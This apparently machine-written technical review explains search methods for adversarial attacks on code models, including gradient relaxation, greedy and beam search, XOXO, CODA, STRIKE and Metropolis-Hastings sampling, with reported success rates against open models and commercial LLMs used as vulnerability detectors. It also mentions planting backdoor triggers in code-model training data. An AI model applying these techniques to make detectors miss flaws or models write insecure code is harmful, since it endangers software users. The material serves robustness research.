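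The attacker wants the z and u with the highest loss. The switches and words are still discrete, so the number of combinations is the same as before. To get a gradient, Srikant and colleagues relax the problem by allowing fractions. Each switch can take any value from 0 to 1, as long as the total is at most k. The word at each site can be a mixture, such as 75% `world` and 25% `hello`, as long as the shares add up to 100%. A network can process the corresponding mixture of embeddings, even though no real program can contain a mixture of words at one site.

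The search method is projected gradient descent. Each round takes a gradient step and then projects the result onto the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. For the switches, the projection clips each value to between 0 and 1. If the total still exceeds k, it instead subtracts the same amount from every switch before clipping, with the amount chosen to make the total exactly k. For each mixture of words, it subtracts a common amount from the shares and replaces negative results with 0, so that the shares add up to 1.

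### The five-site example by hand

For k = 2, the following calculation reaches one of the toy function's 1,000 candidates in eight gradient steps. The gradient values are invented, and they stay constant to keep the arithmetic short.

The attacker starts with an even mixture of all ten words at every site and sets each switch to 0.4, so that the total is 2. Suppose the gradient for the five switches is (0.9, 0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0.7) and the step size is 0.5. The first step gives

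`(0.85, 0.45, 0.30, 0.50, 0.75)`

These add up to 2.85, which is 0.85 too much. Subtracting 0.17 from each brings the total back to 2. Repeating this gives the following switches:

| Step | Rename `b` | Rename `r` | Print 1 | Print 2 | Print 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
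| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker now keeps these switches and improves the words. At the site of `b`, every word starts with a share of 0.1. Suppose the gradient is 0.9 for `world`, 0.4 for `hello` and 0 for the rest. One step raises `world` to 0.55 and `hello` to 0.30, and the projection then subtracts 0.065 from all ten shares. After the second step, `world` has 0.75, `hello` has 0.25 and the other words have 0. After the fourth, `world` has a share of 1. The same four gradient calculations can also select `set` for the print statement, which produces the program that Srikant and colleagues use as an example.

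In real networks, the gradient changes after every step, and the search often stops at fractions, which the attacker has to turn into an actual program. Srikant and colleagues treat the fractions as probabilities and draw at random. If the search above had stopped after step 2 and drawn each switch independently, it would have picked exactly `b` and the last print about 45% of the time. In about 22% of draws, it would have picked more than two sites, which breaks the limit.

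### Joint and alternating search, and smoothing

The hand calculation fixed the sites first and then the words. Alternating optimisation repeats these two steps in turn, while joint optimisation updates sites and words together in every step.

The two choices depend on each other because the formula multiplies z by u. A switch goes up only if the current mixture of words at that site looks harmful. The gradient for the words at a site is proportional to its switch, so once the switch reaches 0, the words there stop improving. The search can therefore drop a site before finding the word that would have made it worth choosing.

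Srikant and colleagues found that joint search tends to get stuck at poor solutions. With five sites, joint search took about ten rounds to reach its best result, while alternating search did better after three. Although each alternating round takes about twice as much computation, alternating search still needed less overall.

They also noticed that the loss can jump up and down between neighbouring mixtures of words, so the gradient at one point may lead to a small local peak. To address this, they use randomised smoothing, which replaces the loss at a point with the average loss at ten randomly shifted points nearby. They shift only the words, since this helped most.

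In one example, the model correctly names a function `call`. Renaming a randomly chosen variable to a name taken from the gradient does not change the prediction. Neither does choosing a better site, the argument `a`, and renaming it to `copies`. With smoothing, the search renames `a` to `datetime` instead, and the model predicts `create`.

### What the 52% improvement measures

Srikant and colleagues trained a seq2seq model to name functions, using datasets of about 150,000 Python programs and 700,000 Java programs. They then attacked 2,800 Python and 2,300 Java functions that the model had named perfectly. The attack could use six of the eight transformations from Algorithm 1. The table gives the success rates of alternating search in percent.

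| Language and limit | Random sites, gradient words | Chosen sites | Chosen sites and smoothing | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 1 site | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 | 52% |
| Python, 5 sites | 37.50 | 43.53 | 51.68 | 38% |
| Java, 1 site | 22.93 | 25.95 | 29.08 | 27% |
| Java, 5 sites | 33.16 | 33.41 | 40.53 | 22% |

The 52% improvement in the paper's abstract and the "1.5 times" in its text both refer to the rise from 19.87 to 30.25 in the first row, which is for Python with one changed site. The gain is smaller in the other three rows. The baseline is already a gradient attack that puts well-chosen words at random sites.

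The success rate here also counts parts of names, whereas most studies count whole answers. If the model changes `get_user_id` to `get_item_id`, one of three parts is wrong, so a rate of 30.25% does not mean the attack fooled the model on 30.25% of the functions.

In the first row, choosing the site added 3.29 points, and smoothing, which improves the words, added another 7.09. For Java with five sites, choosing the sites added only a quarter of a point without smoothing, and more with it. The paper's case for optimising sites is weaker than the headline figure suggests, although the gain was positive in every row.

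The 52% may also overstate the advantage over the earlier attack as published. Srikant and colleagues describe that attack as picking one site at random for k = 1, but Algorithm 1 in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' paper tries every transformation, choosing only the site within each at random, and keeps the most damaging one.

The two papers also report different results for random changes. Srikant and colleagues report a success rate of exactly zero when both the site and the word are chosen at random, even with five sites. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that randomly filled dead code alone lowered seq2seq's score by 4 points. Srikant and colleagues attacked only functions that the model had named perfectly, which might explain a lower success rate but hardly a rate of zero.

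Later work on a different kind of model, which predicts whether two pieces of compiled code are similar, supports the idea that the choice of sites matters. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) chooses where to make changes using an explainer, a tool that estimates which instructions influenced a model's output. This gave higher success rates than the baseline in almost all tests, usually with a comparable number of changes.

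### Structural rewrites do not fit a list of positions

The formula for P′ works on a fixed list of positions, swapping the word at a position or filling an empty one with a print statement. It can't turn the `for` loop of `longest_run` into a `while` loop, because that adds a counter, a new condition and two assignments, which no choice of words at the existing positions can produce. Yefet and colleagues make a similar point about swapping statements or operators, which they call "not differentiable" and leave out.

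An attacker could reserve empty positions for every possible rewrite, but each position adds variables to the search. Srikant and colleagues left out loop unrolling and try/catch partly for this reason. They also say both had a negligible effect, although try/catch was the most damaging transformation for seq2seq in the earlier table.

Program sketches handle structure better because the attacker applies the rewrite first and then computes gradients on the result. However, the attacker has to go back to enumerating the rewrites.

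More recent attacks similarly separate renaming from structural rewrites. *HogVul* (2026) alternates between the two when it attacks models that detect security flaws. It hides parts of the code to find where the model is most sensitive, then applies rewrites there, such as restructuring a loop. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) rewrites the structure first and then replaces names in a greedy search, without computing gradients.

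Rounding remains a weakness of relaxed searches, but researchers still use them when words depend on each other. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) plants hidden triggers in training data and optimises all the words of a trigger together, because replacing them one by one misses these dependencies.

### Attacks through a substitute model

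Computing gradients requires the model's weights, which companies do not release for many current models. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) concludes that gradient attacks cannot work on such models. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) says that these attacks can take a great deal of computation on large models even when the weights are public. The only earlier study it names that used gradients on code-writing models is a 2023 test of GPT-2, a small model.

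An attacker who lacks a closed model's weights can compute gradients on a different, open model and use the resulting program against the closed one. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their adversarial programs transferred between models. Two papers from 2026 did find transfer, on other tasks and with much larger models.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, attack systems that find code for a request in plain English. They rename identifiers in an unrelated piece of code so that it looks like a good match for a request such as "fastest way to load data". For each part of a name, they estimate the effect of a replacement with

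`(e_new − e_old) · (sum of the gradients at every occurrence)`

where e_new and e_old are the embeddings of the new and old words. This is essentially DAMP's estimate in different notation, but they apply it to many names at once. The estimated total is a sum with a separate term for each word, so choosing the best replacement for each one separately also gives the best estimated total. No search over combinations is necessary. That independence belongs to the estimate, however, and the model itself may still react to particular pairs of names. Recomputing the gradient in each of five rounds lets later choices take earlier ones into account.

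The researchers computed the changes on a small open model, CodeT5+. The resulting code's similarity to the request rose for over 95% of examples on every other model they tested, including the closed model Voyage-code-3. The transferred changes also beat an adapted version of DAMP that Wang and colleagues ran directly on another open model, OASIS. With similarity multiplied by 100, the average gain was 18.66, compared with 10.45 for DAMP, and the computation took 47 minutes instead of 81.

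Much of this success did not depend on gradients. The attack also favours words that resemble those in the request, which is an obvious way to fool a search engine. Choosing words this way without gradients achieved 80% of the full gain on CodeT5+ and 90% on the larger model Nomic-embed-code.

The effect carried over to general language models. When GPT-5.4-mini had to pick the function that matched a description, its accuracy on Python fell from 96% to 81% after the researchers used gradients to alter two wrong candidates. It fell to 87% when they altered the candidates without gradients. Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy fell from 95% to 79% with gradients and to 88% without them.

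Gradients made a larger difference in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026), which tested language models that label C and C++ functions as vulnerable or harmless. The search uses gradients to propose replacements in a short text and looks for one text that works on many functions, so the attacker does not need a new search for each program. When the text was placed in comments, random text changed 13.2% of correct warnings to "harmless", and gradient-chosen text of the same length changed 91.5%. Comments do not affect the compiled program, so the two texts differed only in their wording.

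Texts from an open model with 14 billion weights also worked on closed models. GPT-4o reversed 87% of its correct warnings under at least one of five kinds of change, and GPT-5-mini reversed 44%. GPT-5-mini's better result is hard to attribute to better understanding, because the model also raised false alarms on 54% of harmless functions.

Direct access to the target usually, but not always, improved the attack. For renaming on a model with 32 billion weights, texts from the smaller model succeeded in 26.9% of cases and texts optimised on the target itself in 92.6%. The direct search took about 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each kind of change. On another detector, CodeAstra, direct search raised the success rate of renaming from 4.7% to 85.4%, but lowered that of text inside a disabled block of code from 42.6% to 16.6%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the search for disabled-block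 text got stuck at a poor solution. If so, a failed gradient search is weak evidence that a model is robust.

The 87% and 44% figures include every warning that at least one of the five changes overturned on its own. Sun and colleagues did not combine changes in the same program, so their figures show how many separate weaknesses a detector has, but not whether two changes that each fail alone would succeed together.

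## When is it enough to add changes one at a time?

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can avoid testing every combination by building one up one change at a time. Greedy search tries each change on its own, keeps the one that raises the loss most, then tries each remaining change on top of it. It repeats this until the model's answer flips or the combination reaches the limit of k changes.

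For `longest_run`, the first step takes 80,002 queries, one for each single change. If that step fills one of the eight sites that take a word, the second step takes 70,002 queries. If the second step fills another, the third takes 60,002. The three steps take about 210,000 queries in total, while trying every set of three changes would take 5.6 × 10¹³.

Many attacks on code models only rename identifiers, the names in a program. They save queries by ranking the identifiers once by importance and then going through the list once. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* that in the worst case, when the attack fails, the number of queries is the number of identifiers times the number of candidate names for each. With ten identifiers and 30 candidates each, that is 300 queries. Testing all the remaining identifiers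 again at every step would take up to 1,650.

Both versions are cheap because they never go back on a choice, which is also how they miss good combinations.

### A pair that greedy search misses

Suppose a model gives the correct answer with 0.90 confidence, and an attacker may make two of three changes, A, B and C. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Changes | Confidence | Drop from 0.90 | Sum of the separate drops |
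|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | |
| B | 0.82 | 0.08 | |
| C | 0.85 | 0.05 | |
| A and B | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| A and C | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Greedy search picks A first because A does the most damage alone. It then adds C and stops with the model's confidence at 0.75. The best pair, B and C, lowers the confidence to 0.40. If the model has only two possible answers, 0.40 is low enough to flip the answer, but 0.75 is not.

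The last two columns show the interactions. A and C don't interact, since their joint effect is exactly the sum of their separate effects. A and B overlap, so together they do less damage than the sum. B and C together do almost four times as much damage as the sum. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found something similar with current coding agents, where combining individually weak transformations can make them effective.

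Beam search reduces the risk of missing such a pair by keeping several candidates at each step. A beam of width two keeps both A and B after the first step and extends each, so it tries B and C together and finds the 0.40. A beam of width w takes roughly w times as much computation as greedy search, because it extends w programs at each step.

A beam of two finds the best pair in this example because, with only three changes, it ends up testing every pair. If there were a fourth change, D, that lowered the confidence to 0.81 alone and never helped in a pair, the beam would keep A and D and miss the pair of B and C, as greedy search did. A wider beam would find that pair, but only a beam nearly as wide as the full list of changes is always enough, because both members of a strong pair can be weak alone.

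### The condition for a guarantee

Greedy search has a guarantee if the attacker's gain is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that allowing another change never lowers the best gain available. Submodular means that a change adds less, or at least no more, when other changes are already in place:

`f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y)   whenever Y contains all of X`

Here f is the gain from a set of changes, and x is one more change. In the example, adding C to the original program gains 0.05, but adding it to B gains 0.42, so the gain is not submodular.

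To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the best set has k changes. At any point in the search, adding all of them would close the gap between the current gain and the best one. With diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it. Greedy search picks a change that is at least as good, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains.

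For two changes, greedy search therefore gets at least 75% of the best gain, and for three at least 70%. As k grows, this minimum falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the example, greedy search gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.50, or 30%, which would be impossible if the gain were submodular.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the gain, so the model's answer may not change. If the best pair of transformations lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.40, a pair that achieves 75% of that gain lowers it only to 0.525, and a model with two possible answers is still correct.

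### What Lei and colleagues proved

Lei and colleagues asked whether text classifiers meet this condition. They define f(S) as the highest score an attacker can give the wrong answer by replacing words only at the positions in S. f is monotone because the attacker can always leave a word as it is. They prove that f is also submodular for two kinds of network.

One is a simplified convolutional network. Its filters slide over the text in windows of a few words, and each filter passes on only its strongest response. Returns diminish because a replacement that produces a weaker response than an earlier one adds nothing. The proof requires that the windows do not overlap, that the final weights are never negative, and that no replacement lowers any filter's response. It also leaves out two ordinary components: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and the softmax layer, which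 turns scores into probabilities.

The other is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The theorem requires that summary to be a single number. Two of the network's weights must be positive, and its activation function must be concave, meaning that it flattens out as its input grows. This excludes ReLU, one of the most common activation functions.

The networks in the paper's own experiments do not meet these conditions. The recurrent network had 512 hidden units instead of one, and the convolutional network kept its dropout. Neither theorem covers transformers, so neither provides a guarantee for attacks on current code models.

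Most attacks also don't follow the definition of f. Because f(S) is the best score over all words at the positions in S, a search that did would have to reconsider its earlier words whenever it added a position. Most greedy attacks instead fix each word when they choose it.

Lei and colleagues also compared three searches on the convolutional network, each allowed to replace 20% of the words. The first used gradients to score each replacement separately and added up the scores. The second was a greedy search that replaced one word at a time. The third, their own method, used gradients to pick up to five words per step and then tested combinations of replacements for those words. The table gives success rates in percent.

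| Task | Sum of gradient scores | One word at a time | Up to five words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 12.8 | 28.4 | 45.4 |
| Spam | 3.4 | 24.9 | 45.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1 | 45.0 | 55.9 |

Testing words together was more successful and took a fifth to a third as long as testing them one at a time. Interactions between words may explain part of the difference, but Lei and colleagues suggest that noise also contributed. Dropout made the network's output slightly random, and the effect of one word was often too small to distinguish from that randomness.

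### Beam search over identifiers

Du and colleagues built BeamAttack, a beam search for code, after finding that attacks which rename identifiers in sequence get stuck. If such an attack picks the wrong name for an early identifier, it never goes back to change it.

BeamAttack first groups identifiers by the kind of statement they appear in, such as a loop or a condition, and starts with the kinds that were most vulnerable in earlier tests. For each identifier in a group, a language model suggests 30 names that suit the surrounding code, and the search takes the name that lowers the model's confidence most. It then keeps the best two, three or five programs, depending on the task, and extends them. At the end, it goes back over the identifiers it has already renamed, because a name that it rejected early may have become the best choice after later renamings. (Auto-SPT, a tool that composes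 a more varied set of transformations, uses beam search too.)

Du and colleagues compared BeamAttack with ALERT, an earlier attack that also uses natural-looking names, in 18 combinations of model, task and dataset. BeamAttack had a higher success rate in all 18, with an average relative improvement of 20.85%. It also needed fewer queries, averaging 1,690 compared with ALERT's 1,920. In one test on clone detection, which asks whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the success rate rose from 14.48% with ALERT to 22.43% with BeamAttack, but in one test on vulnerability detection it rose only from 0.14% to 0.17%.

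The comparison does not isolate the effect of the beam, because BeamAttack also handles identifiers in a different order. BeamAttack's advantage was also reversed in a later comparison. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues ran both attacks using each one's published code and recommended settings. BeamAttack succeeded on 14.16% of clone-detection cases and ALERT on 17.85%. On code summarisation (describing code in plain English), BeamAttack succeeded on 37.26% and ALERT on 48.44%. The two studies used somewhat different sets of models, but the reversal makes it hard to claim that a beam of this width reliably helps.

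### Greedy Cayley Graph Search

In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues propose Greedy Cayley Graph Search, a two-phase method that tests each change on its own only once.

In the exploration phase, the search draws a random set of changes and applies each one separately to the original program. It runs the model on each changed program and stores the model's confidence. If any single change makes the model fail, the search stops.

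In the composition phase, the search sorts the changes by their stored scores, with the lowest confidence first. It starts from the original program and adds the changes in that order, running the model after each addition. It skips any change that conflicts with an earlier one, such as one that renames the same variable. If the model has not failed by the end of the list, the search draws another set, keeps the old scores, and repeats both phases until it runs out of queries.

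For a classifier, confidence is the probability it assigns to the correct class. For a model that writes code, confidence is the average log-probability of the words in its output. This average is only an indirect measure of correctness, but earlier research found that correct answers tend to have higher confidence.

Ordinary greedy search retests every remaining change after each step, whereas this search uses scores measured on the original program. In the earlier example, it would store 0.80, 0.82 and 0.85 and add A, then B, then C. With a limit of two changes, it would finish at 0.79, a worse result than ordinary greedy search would reach. But it has no such limit, so it would add all three changes and might benefit from the interaction between B and C, provided that A did not interfere.

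#### The monotonicity claim

The search rests on an observation that Štorek and colleagues call monotonicity. If two changes each lower the model's confidence, then making both should lower it at least as far as the stronger one alone:

`confidence after both ≤ the lower of the two separate confidences`

To test this, they sampled pairs of changes that each lowered confidence, and compared the confidence after applying both changes with the lower of the two values from applying each alone. A one-tailed t-test, which checks whether an average difference lies in a predicted direction, gave p-values below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ across two sets of coding tasks and several open models.

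This is strong evidence that the claim holds on average, but a t-test cannot show that it holds for every pair. If the combination lowered confidence by a further 0.02 in 700 of 1,000 pairs and raised it by 0.02 in the other 300, the p-value would be around 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than the reported limit, even though the claim would be false for 300 of the pairs. *XOXO* words the claim as a tendency.

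Greedy search could fail even if every pair obeyed the rule. All three pairs in the earlier example obey it, since A and B together reach 0.79, below the 0.80 that A reaches alone, and the other two pairs go even lower. Monotonicity is a reason to keep adding changes, but choosing which ones to add requires something closer to submodularity.

The test used only changes that lowered confidence on their own, but the search's composition phase works through the whole sorted list, including changes that raised confidence.

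#### The tree and the actual programs

The "Cayley graph" in the name is a diagram in which each point is a sequence of changes and each line adds or undoes one change. Štorek and colleagues assume a free group, for which this diagram is an infinite tree where paths that split never meet again. But renaming different variables produces the same program in any order, so the six possible orders of three renamings end at six separate points in the tree that all represent one program.

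The duplicates add little work in practice, because the composition phase follows a single sorted path and never visits them. The search is more constrained than the tree suggests, however. It can in principle undo a step by applying its inverse, but in the experiments it skipped any renaming whose old or new name had appeared in an earlier step of the same composition. Undoing a renaming reuses both names, so an unhelpful early renaming stayed in place for the rest of the path.

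#### How much composition added

In the bug tests, language models wrote short Python functions, and the search renamed identifiers in other code that the models received with the task. An attack succeeded if the model wrote a correct function before the renaming and one that failed a test after it. The baseline was an unguided search that ran only the exploration phase, so it never combined changes. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, on two task collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

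| Model | HumanEval+, single changes | HumanEval+, both phases | MBPP+, single changes | MBPP+, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 76.90 | 85.69 | 95.27 | 96.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 43.50 | 50.63 | 73.17 | 75.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 70.84 | 76.03 | 81.29 | 84.53 |
| Codestral 22B | 74.15 | 78.70 | 98.99 | 99.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.73 | 97.11 | 99.88 | 99.88 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 88.36 | 90.73 | 99.55 | 99.89 |

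Combining changes helped most where single changes failed on many functions. The largest gain from combining them was 8.79 percentage points, for DeepSeek Coder 33B on HumanEval+. The average gain was about 5 points on HumanEval+ and about 1 on MBPP+, where there was often little room for improvement. A single renaming was enough to make most of these models fail if the search tried enough different renamings.

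In a smaller test, where success meant getting the model to write working but insecure code, composition lowered the success rate for DeepSeek Coder 33B from 66.67% to 63.97%. Štorek and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tasks. They also tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but ran only the full search on one and only the unguided search on the other, so the two searches can't be compared on either model.

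Combinations mattered more in clone detection. Against CodeBERT, a small code model from 2020, the search succeeded in 72.27% of cases, while the best competing method succeeded in 42.87% with almost the same number of queries. The successful programs had an average of 4.13 renamed identifiers, compared with averages of 1.1 to 2.6 for the open models in the bug tests.

Štorek and colleagues also tried a warm-up that uses other programs to learn which renamings usually lower the model's confidence. Against a vulnerability detector based on CodeT5+, this cut the average attack from 177 queries to 46. But the warm-up took about 1.66 million queries, so it would save queries overall only after about 12,700 attacks.

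These experiments only rename identifiers. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that other transformations may give different results, and there is good reason to expect this. Renaming one variable leaves the others available for renaming, so a stored list of changes stays usable. But in `longest_run`, the variable `i` exists only after the `while` rewrite, so the exploration phase could not have scored renaming it.

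### Settling structure before names

Staged searches deal with this problem by choosing the program's structure first and then its names, so the program's sites no longer change during renaming.

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) presents a staged search called CODA. It takes its changes from reference programs, which are training programs that the model puts in its second most likely class for the program under attack. CODA samples 256 of these and keeps the 64 most similar to that program, ignoring names in the comparison.

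CODA then makes the structure of the target program more like that of the references. Its 20 rules cover loops, branches, arithmetic shorthand such as `i += 1`, and constants. It applies each rule with a probability that depends on how common the new form is among the references. If the references contain 30 `while` loops and 10 `for` loops, each `for` loop in the target has a 75% chance of becoming a `while` loop. CODA produces several random versions this way and keeps the one most similar to the references.

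Next, CODA renames the target's identifiers to names from the references, starting with the pairs closest in meaning. It runs the model after each renaming to see whether the answer has changed. Similarity to the references guides the whole search, so CODA does not query the model to compare candidates.

In one of the paper's examples, CodeBERT correctly classifies a sorting function with 96.52% confidence. The reference checks whether a number is a palindrome, meaning it reads the same backwards. CODA turns the sorting function's `for` loops into `while` loops and renames `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, as in the reference. The function still sorts, but the model now labels it a palindrome check with 90.88% confidence. ALERT and another attack, CARROT, had failed to fool the model on this function.

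Tian and colleagues tested CODA on 15 models, made by training CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 for five tasks each. For each base model, CODA caused misclassifications on an average of 71% to 74% of the programs that the models had classified correctly. Across all 15 models, it found 88.05% more failures than CARROT and 72.51% more than ALERT. The whole test took 197 hours with CODA, 291 with CARROT and 375 with ALERT.

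The references accounted for much of CODA's success. With randomly chosen training programs as references, its success rate on CodeBERT fell from 73.04% to 30.83%. Structural changes also needed guidance from the references to help much. Making them at random before the renaming gave a success rate of 63.08%, compared with 62.73% for no structural changes.

CODA makes a single pass, changing the program's structure first and then its names. Tian and colleagues call this a weakness and suggest trying further rounds when the first fails.

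### A search that narrows

STRIKE, an attack Duan and colleagues published in September 2026, makes its structural changes in three stages. It inserts dead code, then rewrites loops and conditions, then reorders independent statements. A language model proposes ten rewrites for each block of code, and STRIKE keeps up to five that parse correctly and stay close to the original.

Each structural stage starts with three candidates. STRIKE runs the model on all of them, and if the best one improves on the best program so far, it makes three new candidates from it. If none improves, it makes other candidates from the best program so far. After two failed rounds in a row, it reduces the number of candidates from three to two, and after two more, from two to one. Any improvement resets the number to three. A stage with no improvements ends after 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 queries.

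This resembles a beam search, except that all the new candidates come from a single program. In the earlier example, STRIKE would test A, B and C, keep only A, and never try B and C together without A. Duan and colleagues also tested starting widths of two and four. Settings larger than their defaults generally raised the success rate only slightly, but sometimes doubled or quadrupled the number of queries.

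The renaming stage is a full greedy search that can continue past a step that doesn't help. At each step, STRIKE tests up to 30 names for every identifier it has not yet renamed and makes the change that gives the lowest model score, even if that score is no lower than before. It stops after two steps in a row without a decrease and returns the best program found. This lets it find some pairs of renamings that ordinary greedy search would miss. If every single renaming slightly raises the score, ordinary greedy search stops at once, while STRIKE makes the one that raises it least and then tests a second renaming on top of it.

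On clone detection, STRIKE succeeded in 35.50% of cases on average, compared with 24.55% for CODA. On code summarisation, it succeeded in 73.51%, compared with 48.44% for ALERT. A summarisation attack succeeds when the model's summary no longer shares any four-word sequence with the reference summary. On vulnerability detection, STRIKE reached 98.54% and CODA 93.32%, but the detectors were easy to fool because they were right only about 64% of the time before any attack.

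With CodeBERT as the target, the attack took an average of 906 queries for clone detection, 1,505 for vulnerability detection and 155 for summarisation. It also took about four or five requests per program to the language model that generates the rewrites. The rewrites are not proven equivalent to the original code. Automatic checks passed 92.64% of the rewritten loops and conditions, rejected 1.83% and were inconclusive for the rest.

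Both papers measured success rates without one of the two parts, which gives some idea of how much structure and names interact. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of programs on which at least one part would succeed by itself if the two parts' successes were independent. All figures are percentages averaged over tasks.

| Search and model | Names only | Structure only | Both | At least one, if unrelated |
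|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA, CodeBERT | 62.7 | 35.1 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| CODA, GraphCodeBERT | 62.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 | 72.3 |
| CODA, CodeT5 | 50.7 | 38.2 | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| STRIKE, CodeBERT | 63.0 | 28.9 | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| STRIKE, CodeGPT | 53.2 | 29.3 | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| STRIKE, CodeT5 | 48.4 | 37.5 | 64.7 | 67.7 |

The last two columns are close in every row, so the combined searches may succeed more often only because renaming works on some programs and restructuring on others, rather than because structure and names reinforce each other. A joint effect is still possible, because programs that are easy to attack one way are probably easy to attack the other way too, which would make the true figure in the last column lower. A direct measure of this effect would be the share of programs that withstand each part alone but not both together.

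## What do random, evolutionary and tree searches find when only the model's output is visible?

Greedy search never undoes a change, so one poor early choice can keep it from finding the best combination. Other searches address this by sometimes accepting a worse program, keeping several candidates at once, or recording how whole sequences of changes turned out. They need a score for each candidate, which the model's output usually provides, but they don't need gradients.

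The simplest alternative is random search, which draws candidates independently and keeps the best. This independence makes it the natural baseline, and a more elaborate search is worth using only if it finds more failures with the same budget.

Most of the experiments below date from 2017 to 2023, so their success rates are for older models, but the searches work the same way on newer ones.

### Sampling that sometimes accepts a worse program

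In *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) built the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), an attack that adapts a standard method for drawing random samples from a complicated distribution.

MHM works on one program at a time. At each step, it picks one of the program's identifiers at random and a random new name for it. The score is the probability that the model gives to all the wrong answers together, which is 1 minus its confidence in the correct one. MHM then decides by chance whether to keep the renaming:

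`chance of accepting = min(1, (1 − confidence after) / (1 − confidence before))`

Suppose a model names `longest_run` correctly with 0.90 confidence, and renaming `best` to `total` lowers this to 0.60. The ratio is 0.40 / 0.10 = 4, so MHM always accepts the renaming. If the next renaming raises the confidence from 0.60 to 0.70, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40, and MHM accepts this worse program with 75% probability. If it rejects the renaming, it goes back to the previous program and draws again. MHM stops after a fixed number of steps and returns the misclassified programs it passed through.

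A sampler can leave a dead end because it sometimes accepts a worse program. In the earlier example with three changes, greedy search chose change A first and missed the best pair, B and C. If a sampler had also started with A, undoing A would lower the score from 0.20 to 0.10. The sampler would accept that step half the time and could then find B and C.

However, the acceptance rule may favor damaging programs only weakly, because in the long run the sampler visits each program in proportion to its score. If one program in a thousand scores 0.60 and the rest score 0.10, the sampler spends only about 0.6% of its time on the damaging ones, six times as much as random draws would. The preference is much stronger against a very confident model, because a score that starts at 0.001 can rise several hundredfold.

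Zhang, Li and colleagues used MHM to attack two models that recognise which of 104 programming exercises a C or C++ program solves. They tested each model on 1,000 programs that it had classified correctly. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of them against an LSTM, which reads code as a sequence, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, which reads the syntax tree. ASTNN was less robust even though it was more accurate on unchanged programs, at 98.2% compared with 92.9% for the LSTM. In one successful attack, MHM renamed `sushu`, which is Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex`.

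They also tried a genetic search designed for English text. It fooled the LSTM on 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of the altered programs were valid code, so the true success rate was 10.3%. The invalid code came from word replacements that ignored the rules of the programming language, so this result is not evidence against genetic search in general.

### Sampling whole sequences of transformations

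MHM only renames, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Optimization of Program Obfuscation*, use the same kind of sampling to choose a sequence of varied transformations. Obfuscation rewrites a program to make it hard to understand, and they use it to defend against JSNice, a tool that uses machine learning to guess the original variable names in obfuscated JavaScript.

Here the sampler's current state is a sequence of transformations. Each step inserts, removes or replaces a few of them at random. The acceptance rule is

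`chance of accepting = min(1, exp(σ · (new score − old score)))`

The constant σ, which MHM's rule lacks, controls how strongly the search prefers higher-scoring sequences. With σ = 10, a sequence that scores 0.05 lower than the current one has a 61% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 0.3 lower has a 5% chance. With a very large σ, the search rejects almost every lower-scoring sequence.

Liu and colleagues trained a simple language model on the structure of ordinary programs and used it to score how unusual the obfuscated code is. This score had a correlation of 0.97 with how hard the code was for JSNice, so the search can use it to try thousands of sequences (they give 10,000 trials as an example) without running JSNice. The search keeps the best sequence seen so far and stops early if the score barely changes.

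The baseline was Google's Closure Compiler, which applies its transformations in a fixed order. The test files from well-known projects had 1,497 local variables and arguments. JSNice recovered the names of 1,211 after Closure's fixed sequence, 891 after the sampled sequences (26% fewer than with Closure), and 1,033 after a greedy version of the search (15% fewer). Sampling clearly did better than greedy search in this test, which is one of the few direct comparisons of the two over sequences of different transformations.

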